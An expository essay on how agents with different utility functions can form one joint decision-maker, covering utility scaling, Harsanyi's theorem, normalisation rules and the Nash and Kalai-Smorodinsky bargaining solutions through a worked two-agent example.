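# Combining agents with different utility functions into one: bargaining solutions, social choice rules and the agents' own views of fairness

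## Background: what two agents must settle before they can act as one

Agents that want different things can often do better together, and one way to act together is to hand their decisions to a single decision-maker that serves them all. Two business partners may write one plan for a firm they both own, or two governments may bind themselves to a treaty. The theory of how to set up such a decision-maker draws on three fields. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its preferences and beliefs. Bargaining theory studies the agreements that parties with conflicting interests reach or ought to reach. Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision.

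Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes the situation as "two agents building a third". His examples range from a couple buying a household robot that will take orders from both of them to two nations that could deploy one very powerful AI system together or race to build rival ones. In each case the parties have to agree on how far the machine will serve each of them, and if they find this too hard to negotiate, they fall back on separate machines that compete. This third agent is a joint agent, meaning a single decision-maker that acts for several agents after they have agreed how to combine their preferences. A joint agent could also be a trustee with written instructions, or the original agents themselves once they have committed to a common rule.

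Before a joint agent can choose anything, the agents forming it must settle how much each one's preferences count. The obvious way is to use numbers, and the first difficulty is deciding what those numbers mean.

### What a utility number records

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences over gambles. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to none. We can't predict from this ranking alone whether the agent would choose vanilla for certain or a gamble that yields either chocolate or nothing. To find out, we vary the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at a 5 in 8 chance of chocolate, then vanilla's utility is five-eighths of the way from that of nothing to that of chocolate, so we can assign 0 to nothing, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate.

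Many other numbers represent the same preferences. Doubling 0, 5 and 8 and then adding 5 gives 5 for nothing, 15 for vanilla and 21 for chocolate. The gamble now has an expected utility of 5/8 × 21 + 3/8 × 5 = 15, which still equals the value of vanilla, so the agent behaves as before. An entry titled *utility function* on the forum LessWrong, which uses the same ice creams, explains that such changes preserve the relative sizes of the intervals, so the step from vanilla to chocolate remains 60 per cent of the size of the step from nothing to vanilla. Apart from the order of the three outcomes, that ratio is the only information the numbers contain about them.

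*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), from which modern bargaining theory grew, lists conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two prospects, and its comparisons are transitive. Given three prospects in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as it was. An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function u for which the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If u is such a function, so is au + b for any positive a and any b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general result that no other functions qualify, so the agent's preferences determine everything about u except its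 zero and its unit.

An agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. That choice doesn't affect what an agent decides alone, but it does affect comparisons between two agents' utilities. The instruction "give both the same utility" has no meaning until somebody chooses a zero point and a unit for each agent. People may still have good grounds for comparing one person's gain with another's, but those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the two utility functions.

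### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben can do one of two things together. Ann's favourite is worth 12 to her and 2 to Ben, written (12, 2). Ben's favourite is worth (0, 8). If they fail to agree, they get (0, 0).

That last pair is the disagreement point, the utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement. Setting it to zero follows Nash, who used the freedom to choose each utility function's zero. This choice leaves the units open. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any one agent can bring about disagreement alone, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent. His main example is a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff that the candidate will charge on European goods. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

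Ann and Ben can also let chance decide. If they take Ann's favourite with probability p and Ben's favourite otherwise, Ann expects 12p and Ben expects 8 − 6p. A fair coin therefore gives them (6, 5). Writing x for Ann's utility and y for Ben's, and eliminating p, gives the line

y = 8 − x/2, for x from 0 to 12.

The feasible set consists of all combinations of utilities that the agents can reach together, including by lottery. Here it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 2) and (0, 8). Lotteries make the set convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points also lies inside it. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies. They can toss a coin or let Sunday's weather decide. Each person's utility from the coin toss is the average of their utilities from the two outings.

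The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no agent can gain without another losing. For Ann and Ben, it is the sloping line from (0, 8) to (12, 2). A deal worth (4, 4) is below it, because moving to (4, 6) would help Ben without hurting Ann. Most of the theory assumes that sensible agents end up on the frontier. Kıbrıs treats this assumption as widely accepted in the field, but notes that some dispute that it describes real negotiations.

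Requiring Ann and Ben to have equal utility does not settle which lottery to choose, because the answer depends on the scale and zero of each utility function. With the original numbers, their utilities on the frontier are equal at 5⅓ each, which takes a lottery with a 4 in 9 chance of Ann's favourite. Halving all of Ann's numbers leaves her preferences unchanged, but the two options become (6, 2) and (0, 8), and equalising their utilities, now at 4 each, takes a 2 in 3 chance of Ann's favourite. Ann does much better under the second lottery, although nothing about her or Ben has changed. Shifting the zero can make equality impossible. If we add 10 to Ann's original numbers, she never has less than 10 and Ben never has more than 8, so no lottery equalises their utilities.

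Turning a real situation into a set of points also discards information about it. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, so swapping the two gives Bill a gain of 8 and Jack a gain of 3. Each possible exchange becomes a point on the graph in this way, and lotteries fill the space between the points. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point then count as the same problem, however different they are in the world. Kıbrıs says this assumption, called welfarism, has drawn criticism. It ignores, for example, that Ann may have done most of the work that made the deal possible, or that Ben may have let her have her way last time, because neither fact would change the triangle.

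### From a point on the frontier to a pair of weights

A weighted sum is a joint utility function that multiplies each agent's utility by a weight and adds the results. If Ann's utility x has weight a and Ben's utility y has weight b, the joint agent ranks outcomes by ax + by. When the feasible set is convex, every point on the frontier is a best choice for some weighted sum, so restricting the joint agent to weighted sums does not exclude any outcome that Ann and Ben might sensibly want.

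The argument uses a supporting line, a straight line that touches the feasible set without cutting through it. For any point P on the frontier, the points that are better than P for both agents fill the quadrant above and to the right of P. None of them is feasible, because otherwise Ann and Ben could both gain and P would not be on the frontier. The feasible set and the quadrant are therefore convex regions that do not overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such regions. The line must pass through P, because P belongs to the feasible set and is also the corner of the quadrant. It cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. So its equation has the form ax + by = c, with neither a nor b negative and at least one of them positive. The feasible set lies on or below the line, so no feasible outcome has a higher weighted sum ax + by than P.

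Critch proves the same result for machines. There, the agents choose a policy, a rule that fixes how the machine will act after any history of observations and past actions. Convexity comes from letting the machine draw a random number at the start, use it to select one of several policies, and follow that policy from then on.

The slope of the line gives the weights. Along Ann and Ben's frontier, Ben loses half a unit for each unit Ann gains. A weighted sum stays constant along the frontier only if one unit of Ann's counts as much as half a unit of Ben's, which means a weight of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben.

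| Weights (Ann : Ben) | Sum at (12, 2) | Sum at (0, 8) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 14 | 8 | Ann's favourite |
| 1 : 2 | 16 | 16 | any point on the frontier |
| 1 : 3 | 18 | 24 | Ben's favourite |

Weights have meaning only relative to the scales on which the two agents' utilities are measured, so weights of 1 to 2 don't imply that Ben matters twice as much as Ann. If Ann's numbers are halved again, the frontier runs from (0, 8) to (6, 2) and Ben loses one unit for each unit Ann gains. The weights that keep the weighted sum constant along the frontier are then 1 to 1, although the situation is the same.

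The argument depends on convexity. Suppose Ann and Ben have a third option, a compromise worth (5, 5), and cannot use lotteries. Neither of the other two options is better for both, so the compromise is on the frontier, yet no weighted sum ever selects it. It matches or beats Ann's favourite only if Ben's weight is at least 7/3 of Ann's, and it matches or beats Ben's favourite only if Ben's weight is at most 5/3 of Ann's. In optimisation, a point that some weighted sum can reach is called "supported", and *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) studies how supported points behave when the problem is transformed. Ann and Ben need only a coin. Tossing it to choose between the other two options gives them (6, 5), which is better than the compromise for Ann and no worse for Ben, so the compromise is no longer on the frontier.

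The converse also holds if both weights are positive. Any point that maximises the weighted sum is then on the frontier, because a change that helped one agent without hurting the other would raise the sum. The lecture slides *Convex sets* state both directions for minimising rather than maximising. The converse can fail if one weight is zero. Under Kıbrıs's assumption that agents can throw utility away, (12, 0) is feasible as well as (12, 2). A joint agent that gives all its weight to Ann is indifferent between the two, even though Ben could gain 2 without Ann losing anything. Critch allows zero weights, and his result still holds in both directions because he uses a slightly looser standard, which counts a policy as Pareto optimal whenever no other policy is strictly better for both agents.

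### What the weights leave open

The supporting-line argument starts from an outcome and derives weights from it. Ann and Ben have neither, so they still have to decide where the weights come from. Harsanyi's theorem, a result in social choice theory, gives a separate reason for a joint agent to maximise a weighted sum, but it does not supply the weights either. Critch considers letting the parties bargain over the weights directly, but rejects the idea for parties with different beliefs about the world. His objection does not apply to Ann and Ben, who for now agree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives, as a special case, that when the parties' beliefs agree, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum whose weights stay fixed over time.

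Choosing the weights has proved hard even for people with no stake in the outcome. The forum post *Gains from trade* describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, to find a single way of resolving negotiations or merging rival moral theories. Weighting the utility functions and maximising the sum seemed clearly right to the participants, but every way of choosing the weights had problems. The post calls the method with the most good properties, which sets each party's best attainable outcome to 1 and its worst to 0, "a very silly one".

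Even after Ann and Ben agree on weights, the weighted sum may not settle which offer to choose. At 1 to 2, every point on their frontier scores 16, from the one where Ann gets 12 to the one where she gets nothing, so the sum gives the joint agent no reason to prefer any of them. A curved frontier can avoid this tie. In one version of the tariff negotiation, Kıbrıs gives the Union a utility of 1 − t and the candidate a utility of √t, where t is the tariff rate, between 0 and 1. That frontier is curved, and equal weights select a tariff of one quarter. But lotteries between two fixed options produce straight stretches, and when the points on a stretch tie, Ann and Ben need something beyond the weights to choose among them.

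There are four main answers to these two questions. The agents can put their utilities on a common scale by some fixed rule and add them up. They can apply a symmetric bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome from every feasible set with a disagreement point and treats agents in identical positions identically. They can use a procedure that derives a single result from each agent's own idea of a fair outcome. Or they can do without a shared standard of fairness, and each agent can refuse, at least some of the time, offers it finds unfair.

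## Adding up utilities on a common scale

The case for adding utilities rests on a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The supporting-line argument shows only that, for one outcome Ann and Ben might want, there is a weighted sum that ranks it first. But a joint agent will face many choices and needs preferences that cover all of them. Harsanyi argued that if those preferences are coherent and never go against what the agents agree on, a single weighted sum must represent them.

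### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that each agent's preferences over lotteries meet the conditions for having a utility function, and that the joint agent's preferences do too. It also assumes that whenever every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, the joint agent is indifferent as well. It follows that the joint agent's utility function has the form

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

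where u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utility functions, the w's are fixed weights, and c is a constant that affects no choice.

Harsanyi's own proof was faulty, as Coulhon and Mongin (1989) note, but several sound ones exist. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give one that needs only a table of utilities, and Ann and Ben's case is small enough to work by hand. Start with three outcomes: Ann's favourite at (12, 2), Ben's favourite at (0, 8) and disagreement at (0, 0). The joint agent has some utility for each. Set its utility for disagreement to 0 and call the other two F and G. We need weights a for Ann and b for Ben such that

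12a + 2b = F and 8b = G.

These equations have the solution b = G/8 and a = (F − G/4)/12 for any F and G. So with only three outcomes, any coherent joint agent maximises some weighted sum.

The assumption about indifference matters once there are more outcomes. Suppose a further plan would give Ann 6 and Ben 5 for certain. Both agents are indifferent between this plan and a fair coin toss between the two favourites, so the joint agent must be indifferent too. Since it values a lottery at the average of its parts, its utility for the plan is (F + G)/2, which equals the weighted sum 6a + 5b. The same step works for every other outcome. There is always a pair of lotteries, at least one of which includes the new outcome, between which both agents are indifferent. The joint agent must then be indifferent between them too, so its utility for the new outcome must equal the weighted sum.

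Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that indifference alone allows negative weights. If F is 1 and G is 8, then Ann's weight a is −1/12, and the joint agent treats her gains as losses. To exclude this, we also require the joint agent to prefer any change that helps one agent and hurts nobody. Compare Ann's favourite, worth (12, 2), with a lottery that gives a 1 in 4 chance of Ben's favourite and otherwise disagreement, worth (0, 2). Ann prefers the first and Ben is indifferent, so the joint agent must prefer the first too. This requires F to exceed G/4, which is exactly when Ann's weight is positive.

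It's easy to see what goes wrong for a joint agent that breaks the rule. Suppose it values each favourite at 16 but values the plan at 18, because it likes both parties to get something for certain. Now make the plan slightly worse for both, at 5.9 and 4.9, and let the joint agent's value for it drop to 17. The joint agent will choose this plan over the coin toss, which it values at 16, although Ann and Ben would both rather toss the coin. A forum post about building an AI that serves everybody, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, presses this point on readers who dislike adding utilities: any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every single person. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposed goal for such an AI.)

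Harsanyi's theorem is a strong argument for the form of the joint agent's utility function, but it doesn't determine the weights, because F and G could be anything that respects the agents' shared preferences, and each choice of F and G yields its own pair of weights. The weights may also change when the agents' preferences do. Börgers and Choo note that a joint agent could give Ann almost no weight because it considers her taste bad, or favour Ben because his preferences are unusual, and still satisfy every assumption. In a passage quoted by Mongin (1994), the economist Amartya Sen similarly objected that a proper foundation for utilitarianism would keep the weights the same whatever the individual utilities were. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism but concede that they don't derive equal weights either.

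### Equal ranges

The simplest way to fix the weights is to give every agent's utility the same range:

(utility − worst) / (best − worst).

The joint agent rescales each agent's utilities so that the agent's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, then adds them up. This is meant to give the agents equal say, since no agent's preferences can change the total by more than 1.

The best-known defence of this rule is Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). It starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining preferences can meet a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how the agents rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that we must give up this condition if we want to compare how strongly people feel. The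 only evidence that Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x is how each of them compares x and y with other things. Once Arrow's conditions are weakened accordingly, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies them.

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the point with a case from Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth dies under x and recovers from an illness under y. The preferences alone seem to favour x, but the fifth child has far more at stake. For the utilities to reflect this difference, we need further outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, because an extra toy is worth almost nothing compared with avoiding death.

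Their proof also shows why the weights are equal. Suppose each agent has an outcome that is best for it and worst for everyone else. Swapping two agents and then swapping the labels on their two outcomes restores the original situation, so a joint agent that ignores names and labels must be indifferent between those outcomes. Each outcome scores 1 for one agent and 0 for the rest, so the agents' weights must be equal. Peitler and Schlag assume at least eight possible outcomes for two agents and show that with fewer than five, their axioms no longer determine how to combine the agents' utilities. Ann and Ben's three outcomes are therefore too few on their own.

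Money is another common scale, and it can rank options in the opposite order from a scale on which each group's best attainable surplus is 1. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist that could charge price-sensitive customers $20 and other customers $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price cuts the first group's surplus (what the goods are worth to them beyond what they pay) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the second group's from $61,250 to $80,000, so total surplus is higher with the single price. On the other scale, the first group drops from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the second rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are the same size, the sum of these numbers is higher with two prices.

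### Equal spreads

Sen doubted that equal ranges are uniquely fair, since one could equally well set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and make its utilities for all outcomes sum to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some of these rules are fairer than others. Sen's alternative, for instance, gives different weights to two agents whose utilities are mirror images of each other. They also reject equal ranges and propose equal spreads instead.

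They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat each theory much like an agent. They argue against equal ranges with the example of Sophie, who gives 99 per cent credence to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that sorts every act into permitted or forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so she must tell the truth. An agent that divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable would have the same advantage over one that makes fine distinctions.

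The remedy is to divide each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. An agent that rates nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large standard deviation for its range, so its utilities shrink accordingly. The method is called variance normalisation because it makes all the variances equal. Dividing by the variance wouldn't work, because doubling an agent's numbers would quadruple the variance and so halve the agent's weight in the result.

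Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments that this gives agents equal say. The first is geometric. Treat an agent's utilities for n outcomes as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. An agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes lies on the diagonal where every coordinate is the same, and has no influence on the sum. The further an agent lies from that diagonal, the more influence it has, and its straight-line distance from the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation of its utilities. The argument's weak point is the choice of distance. Measuring by the largest difference leads back to equal ranges, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously right.

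Their second argument borrows from the theory of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how weight will be divided among the other agents, and we give one agent slightly more. Only variance normalisation makes the expected gain, measured in the agent's own normalised utility, the same for every agent. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and ignore how much the change matters to the agent, we get a different rule, which equalises the average utility gap between two randomly chosen outcomes.

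For Ann and Ben, the two normalisations agree if we count only two outcomes, Ann's favourite and Ben's. Ann's utilities are 12 and 0, with a range of 12 and a standard deviation of 6. Ben's are 2 and 8, with a range of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. Both normalisations give Ben twice Ann's weight, and at those weights every point on the frontier has the same weighted sum. This happens whenever two agents want opposite things and we count only two outcomes, because the normalised difference in utility between the outcomes is then the same size for both agents.

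### Scaling from the disagreement point

Neither rule so far gives disagreement any special role. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, builds it into the scale. He sets each agent's utility at the disagreement point to 0, and sets to 1 the most that agent could get from a deal that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. For Ann and Ben this gives

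x/12 + y/8,

which along their frontier equals 1 + x/48. The total keeps rising as Ann gains, so the rule selects Ann's favourite, with a score of 1.25 against 1 for Ben's.

Pivato's first argument for the rule concerns an arbitrator who must choose between bargaining solutions. He assumes that she prefers one solution to another if it is sometimes better for someone and never worse for anyone, that she treats lotteries between solutions consistently, and that she is indifferent between always giving the whole gain to one agent and always giving it to another. Pivato proves that if she can compare all the solutions, she will rank his rule highest.

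On the new scale, Ann's favourite is worth 1 to Ann and ¼ to Ben. An 80 per cent chance of it, with disagreement otherwise, is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.2 to Ben. A lottery that gives Ann the whole gain with probability 0.8, and Ben the whole gain otherwise, is worth the same to each of them. The arbitrator doesn't mind who gets the whole gain, so she values that lottery the same as Ben's favourite for certain. An 80 per cent chance of Ann's favourite is therefore as good to her as the certainty of Ben's, and the certainty of Ann's is better. Ben can object to the premise that 12 for Ann and 8 for Ben are equal gains. Pivato describes his rule as "effectively legislating" that they are morally equivalent.

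His second argument avoids that premise. Suppose people must pick one bargaining solution for a long series of future problems, with an equal chance of occupying each role in each problem. For a certain class of probability distributions over those problems, Pivato's rule gives them the highest expected utility of any solution that is unaffected by rescaling. This is a good reason for Ann and Ben to adopt the rule before they know what they will disagree about. It is a weaker reason for Ben once he knows that they face this problem and that he gets 2.

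Stuart Armstrong's mutual worth rule, from *Gains from trade*, uses nearly the same scale, but its purpose is to make the weights reflect power. Armstrong's example is a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. If their utilities had equal ranges over all imaginable outcomes, a sizeable share of the galaxy's output would go to pleasing the slug. Armstrong instead sets each agent's utility to 0 at the default outcome and to 1 at the outcome it would get if it controlled all the other's decisions. The republic can gain at most a leaf, so that gain counts as 1 and the republic's utility function gets an enormous weight, while the slug could gain a galaxy, so its weight is tiny. For Ann and Ben the formula is again x/12 + y/8, and Ann gets her favourite.

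Unlike Pivato, Armstrong doesn't restrict the choice to deals that both agents prefer to the default, so maximising the sum can leave one of them worse off than if they had never met. A commenter on the post gives an example. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as she does, but each further unit is worth only a ninth as much to him, and he wants no more than 1.9 units. The most Bob can gain is 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utilities by 10. Moving resources from Alice to Bob then raises the sum until he has 1.9 units and she has only 0.1 of the one unit she started with.

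Armstrong replies that such cases are rare, and that an agent who doesn't know whom it will meet should accept the risk, because it is as likely to be in Bob's position as in Alice's and the winner gains more than the loser loses. Commenters doubted that agents ever know so little. If two agents both value resources linearly, the slightly richer one ends up with everything, and most agents have some idea whether they are richer or poorer than those they deal with. Armstrong accepts that an agent with this knowledge may prefer other bargaining solutions. The rule is therefore poorly suited to getting two particular agents to cooperate, since the one who expects to lose can refuse to take part.

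### Which outcomes count

Ann and Ben tie if we count only the two favourites, and Ann wins if we also count disagreement. Counting one more outcome can reverse the result. Suppose they could also end up in a court case that would lower Ann's utility by 12 and leave Ben's unchanged. Neither of them would choose it, and neither would the joint agent.

| Outcomes counted, each equally likely | Weights by range (Ann : Ben) | Weights by standard deviation (Ann : Ben) | Choice |
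|---|---|---|---|
| The two favourites | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 | tie |
| The favourites and disagreement | 1 : 1.5 | 1 : 1.66 | Ann's favourite |
| All of these and the court case | 1 : 3 | 1 : 2.59 | Ben's favourite |

Ann has more to lose than before, so her range is wider, each of her units counts for less, and Ben gets his way. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019) interprets giving agents equal ranges as measuring each agent's utility by what it would pay to take control away from an enemy that wants to harm it. It's unclear why that should decide how two friendly partners divide a gain.

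Variance normalisation also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) shows that listing an option twice can change the weights under every method he considers except equal ranges. Suppose Ann's favourite is a holiday that could start on any of three days, and nobody cares which. If we count it as three outcomes alongside Ben's favourite and disagreement, Ann's standard deviation is 5.88 and Ben's is 2.71. Ben's weight is then more than twice Ann's, and the joint agent switches to Ben's favourite. Armstrong considers this a serious worry because outcomes in the real world differ in many details that no agent cares about.

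These results are a problem because Ann and Ben wanted a rule to settle their disagreement about weights. If the rule needs a list of outcomes first, each of them has a reason to argue about the list. Peitler and Schlag make a similar complaint about a version of relative utilitarianism that lets the planner specify the relevant outcomes, because the planner could justify almost any decision by choosing which outcomes count as relevant.

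Defenders have several replies. Dhillon and Mertens's argument implies that anyone who wants to compare strengths of preference must accept some dependence on other outcomes. Peitler and Schlag add that this dependence can be desirable. In an example they take from Sen, a guest declines the last apple but would take the same apple if there were two. What is fair can likewise depend on what else is available. They also limit the dependence, since dropping an outcome makes no difference if each agent considers it equal to some lottery over those that remain. Disagreement is relevant by this test, because no lottery between the two favourites gives Ben a utility as low as 0, and Peitler and Schlag count it when they apply their rule to wage bargaining.

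Peitler and Schlag's axioms don't settle the court case, because they support two versions of the rule, one that scales utilities over the options actually available and one that scales them over everything possible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to scale once, over all the decisions that might come up, weighted by how likely each was to arise before any evidence came in. Rescaling for each decision separately can produce cycles, in which the joint agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Scaling once also lets a decision matter more to one agent than to another. It would suit Ann and Ben if they were setting up a lasting joint agent, but they would have to agree on a probability for every choice they might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that one will often have little idea how the comparison comes out, and defend their method as a standard of correctness rather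 than a practical procedure.

### Misreporting utilities

All these rules also require the agents' utilities, which agents may misreport. When each agent's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with disagreement included as an outcome, Ann's favourite beats Ben's by 1.25 to 1. But if Ben claims that Ann's favourite is no better for him than disagreement, its score falls to 1 and the two favourites tie. If they then toss a coin, Ben's expected utility on his original scale is 5 instead of 2. Under this rule, an agent usually does best by reporting utilities close to 1 for every outcome it prefers to the result it expects, and close to 0 for the rest.

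Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration because extreme reports have a larger standard deviation, so the rule scales them down more. Suppose Ben knows nothing about Ann's preferences. His best strategy is to make his reported utilities correlate as closely as possible with his real ones across the outcomes that might win. Since the rule fixes the standard deviation of his report, he does this by telling the truth. Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that the method resists lying in this situation. The protection disappears when Ben knows Ann's utilities. The same lie about Ann's favourite raises his standard deviation from 3.40 to 3.77, which lowers his weight, but it still turns his loss into a tie.

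The protection also requires Ann and Ben to agree on how likely each outcome is. The standard deviation depends on these probabilities, so they determine how much an agent loses by exaggerating. If Ben thinks an outcome is much more likely to be in contention than the agreed probabilities imply, he can exaggerate about it and lose little, even though he expects it to matter most. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs one set of probabilities for everybody, but answer that this adds no new difficulty, because agents with different beliefs already can't form a joint agent that is both coherent and faithful to their unanimous preferences.

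Armstrong states that every normalisation that stays on the Pareto frontier, and doesn't simply follow one agent's preferences, will sometimes let an agent gain by lying about its utility function. But the damage may be limited when everyone lies. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies agents who divide a stock of goods by relative utilitarianism and may report any utility function with diminishing returns. Under certain conditions, the only stable outcomes are the divisions the agents would have reached by trading honestly in a market where they all had the same budget.

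## Choosing an outcome by symmetric bargaining rules

Ann and Ben need a common scale to add up their utilities, and either of them could dispute the choices used to fix one. A bargaining solution skips that step and goes directly from the feasible set and the disagreement point to an outcome, so any fairness it has must lie in the rule itself. In the two best-known versions, the outcome doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility.

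This removes some of the trouble over which outcomes to count. The court case has no effect on the solutions described here because it would leave Ann worse off than disagreement, and listing the same holiday three times doesn't change the feasible set. However, the disagreement point now matters a great deal. Ann or Ben might try to move it with threats, but for now it stays at (0, 0).

Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining solution to predict what negotiators will do and using it, as an arbitrator would, to advise them on what they ought to do. Nash had prediction in mind, and assumed two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill". Ann and Ben want advice, so they should ask whether a fair arbitrator would respect each axiom, which is a separate question from whether real negotiators do.

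### The Nash solution

The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over disagreement. On Ann and Ben's frontier the product is

x(8 − x/2),

which is largest at x = 8. Ann gets 8 and Ben gets 4, and they can achieve this with a lottery that has a 2 in 3 chance of Ann's favourite. Economists who model wage talks, or the prices that insurers pay hospitals, commonly assume that the parties end up at this solution or a generalisation of it, as Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes.

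At the Nash solution, a small step along the frontier raises one agent's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. At (8, 4), for example, a step that raises Ann's gain by 1 per cent, from 8 to 8.08, lowers Ben's by 1 per cent, from 4 to 3.96. At (6, 5), raising Ann's gain by 1 per cent lowers Ben's by only 0.6 per cent, so the product of their gains rises as they move towards Ann's favourite outcome. Percentages don't depend on the units of utility, so finding the Nash solution doesn't require comparing Ann's utility with Ben's.

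Nash justified the product with four axioms, and proved that no other solution satisfies all of them:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: a new zero or unit for an agent's utility function changes the numbers but not the outcome they describe.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks, but the chosen outcome is still feasible and the disagreement point is the same, the choice stays the same.

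The last axiom has the same name as Arrow's condition on how to rank two outcomes, but it is about what to choose when some outcomes are no longer available.

Symmetry constrains the outcome only in symmetric problems, and most problems aren't symmetric. If Ann's favourite were worth (8, 0) and Ben's (0, 8), swapping the agents would change nothing, and symmetry and Pareto optimality together would select (4, 4). Scale invariance extends this result to problems that become symmetric after a change of units. If the favourites were worth (16, 0) and (0, 8), we could halve Ann's numbers, find (4, 4) and convert it back to (8, 4). No change of units makes Ann and Ben's actual problem symmetric, because Ann's favourite gives Ben something while Ben's favourite gives Ann nothing.

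Independence closes the gap. Divide Ann's utility by 8 and Ben's by 4. The frontier becomes

x + y = 2,

and runs from (0, 2) to (1.5, 0.5). Now imagine a larger problem in which the frontier continues in a straight line to (2, 0). Swapping the agents leaves this larger triangle unchanged, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Ann and Ben's feasible set is part of the larger triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is the solution to their problem too. Scale invariance lets us return to the original units, which gives Ann 8 and Ben 4.

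The same proof works for every convex feasible set. We choose units so that the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then lie above the line x + y = 2. If one did, the segment from (1, 1) to that point would be feasible by convexity, and points on it close to (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. We can therefore enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric one that also stays on or below the line, and the argument continues as before.

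### Replacing independence with monotonicity

Most criticism of Nash's axioms concerns independence. Suppose Ann's favourite plan becomes unavailable, and the best one left for her is worth (8, 4). That was already the Nash solution, so independence requires Ann and Ben to stay there. Ann now gets the best outcome still available to her, while Ben gets half of his best. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes an objection from the economist William Thomson. If the lost options were mainly good for one agent, he asked, why "should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

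Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. An agent's best payoff is the most it can get from a deal that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. Individual monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows and one agent's best payoff stays the same, the other agent doesn't end up with less.

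Only one solution satisfies these axioms. It gives each agent the same fraction of their best, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ann's best is 12 and Ben's is 8, so the solution is the point on the frontier where x/12 = y/8, which is (48/7, 32/7), or about (6.86, 4.57). Each of them gets four-sevenths of their best. Reaching this point takes a 4 in 7 chance of Ann's favourite.

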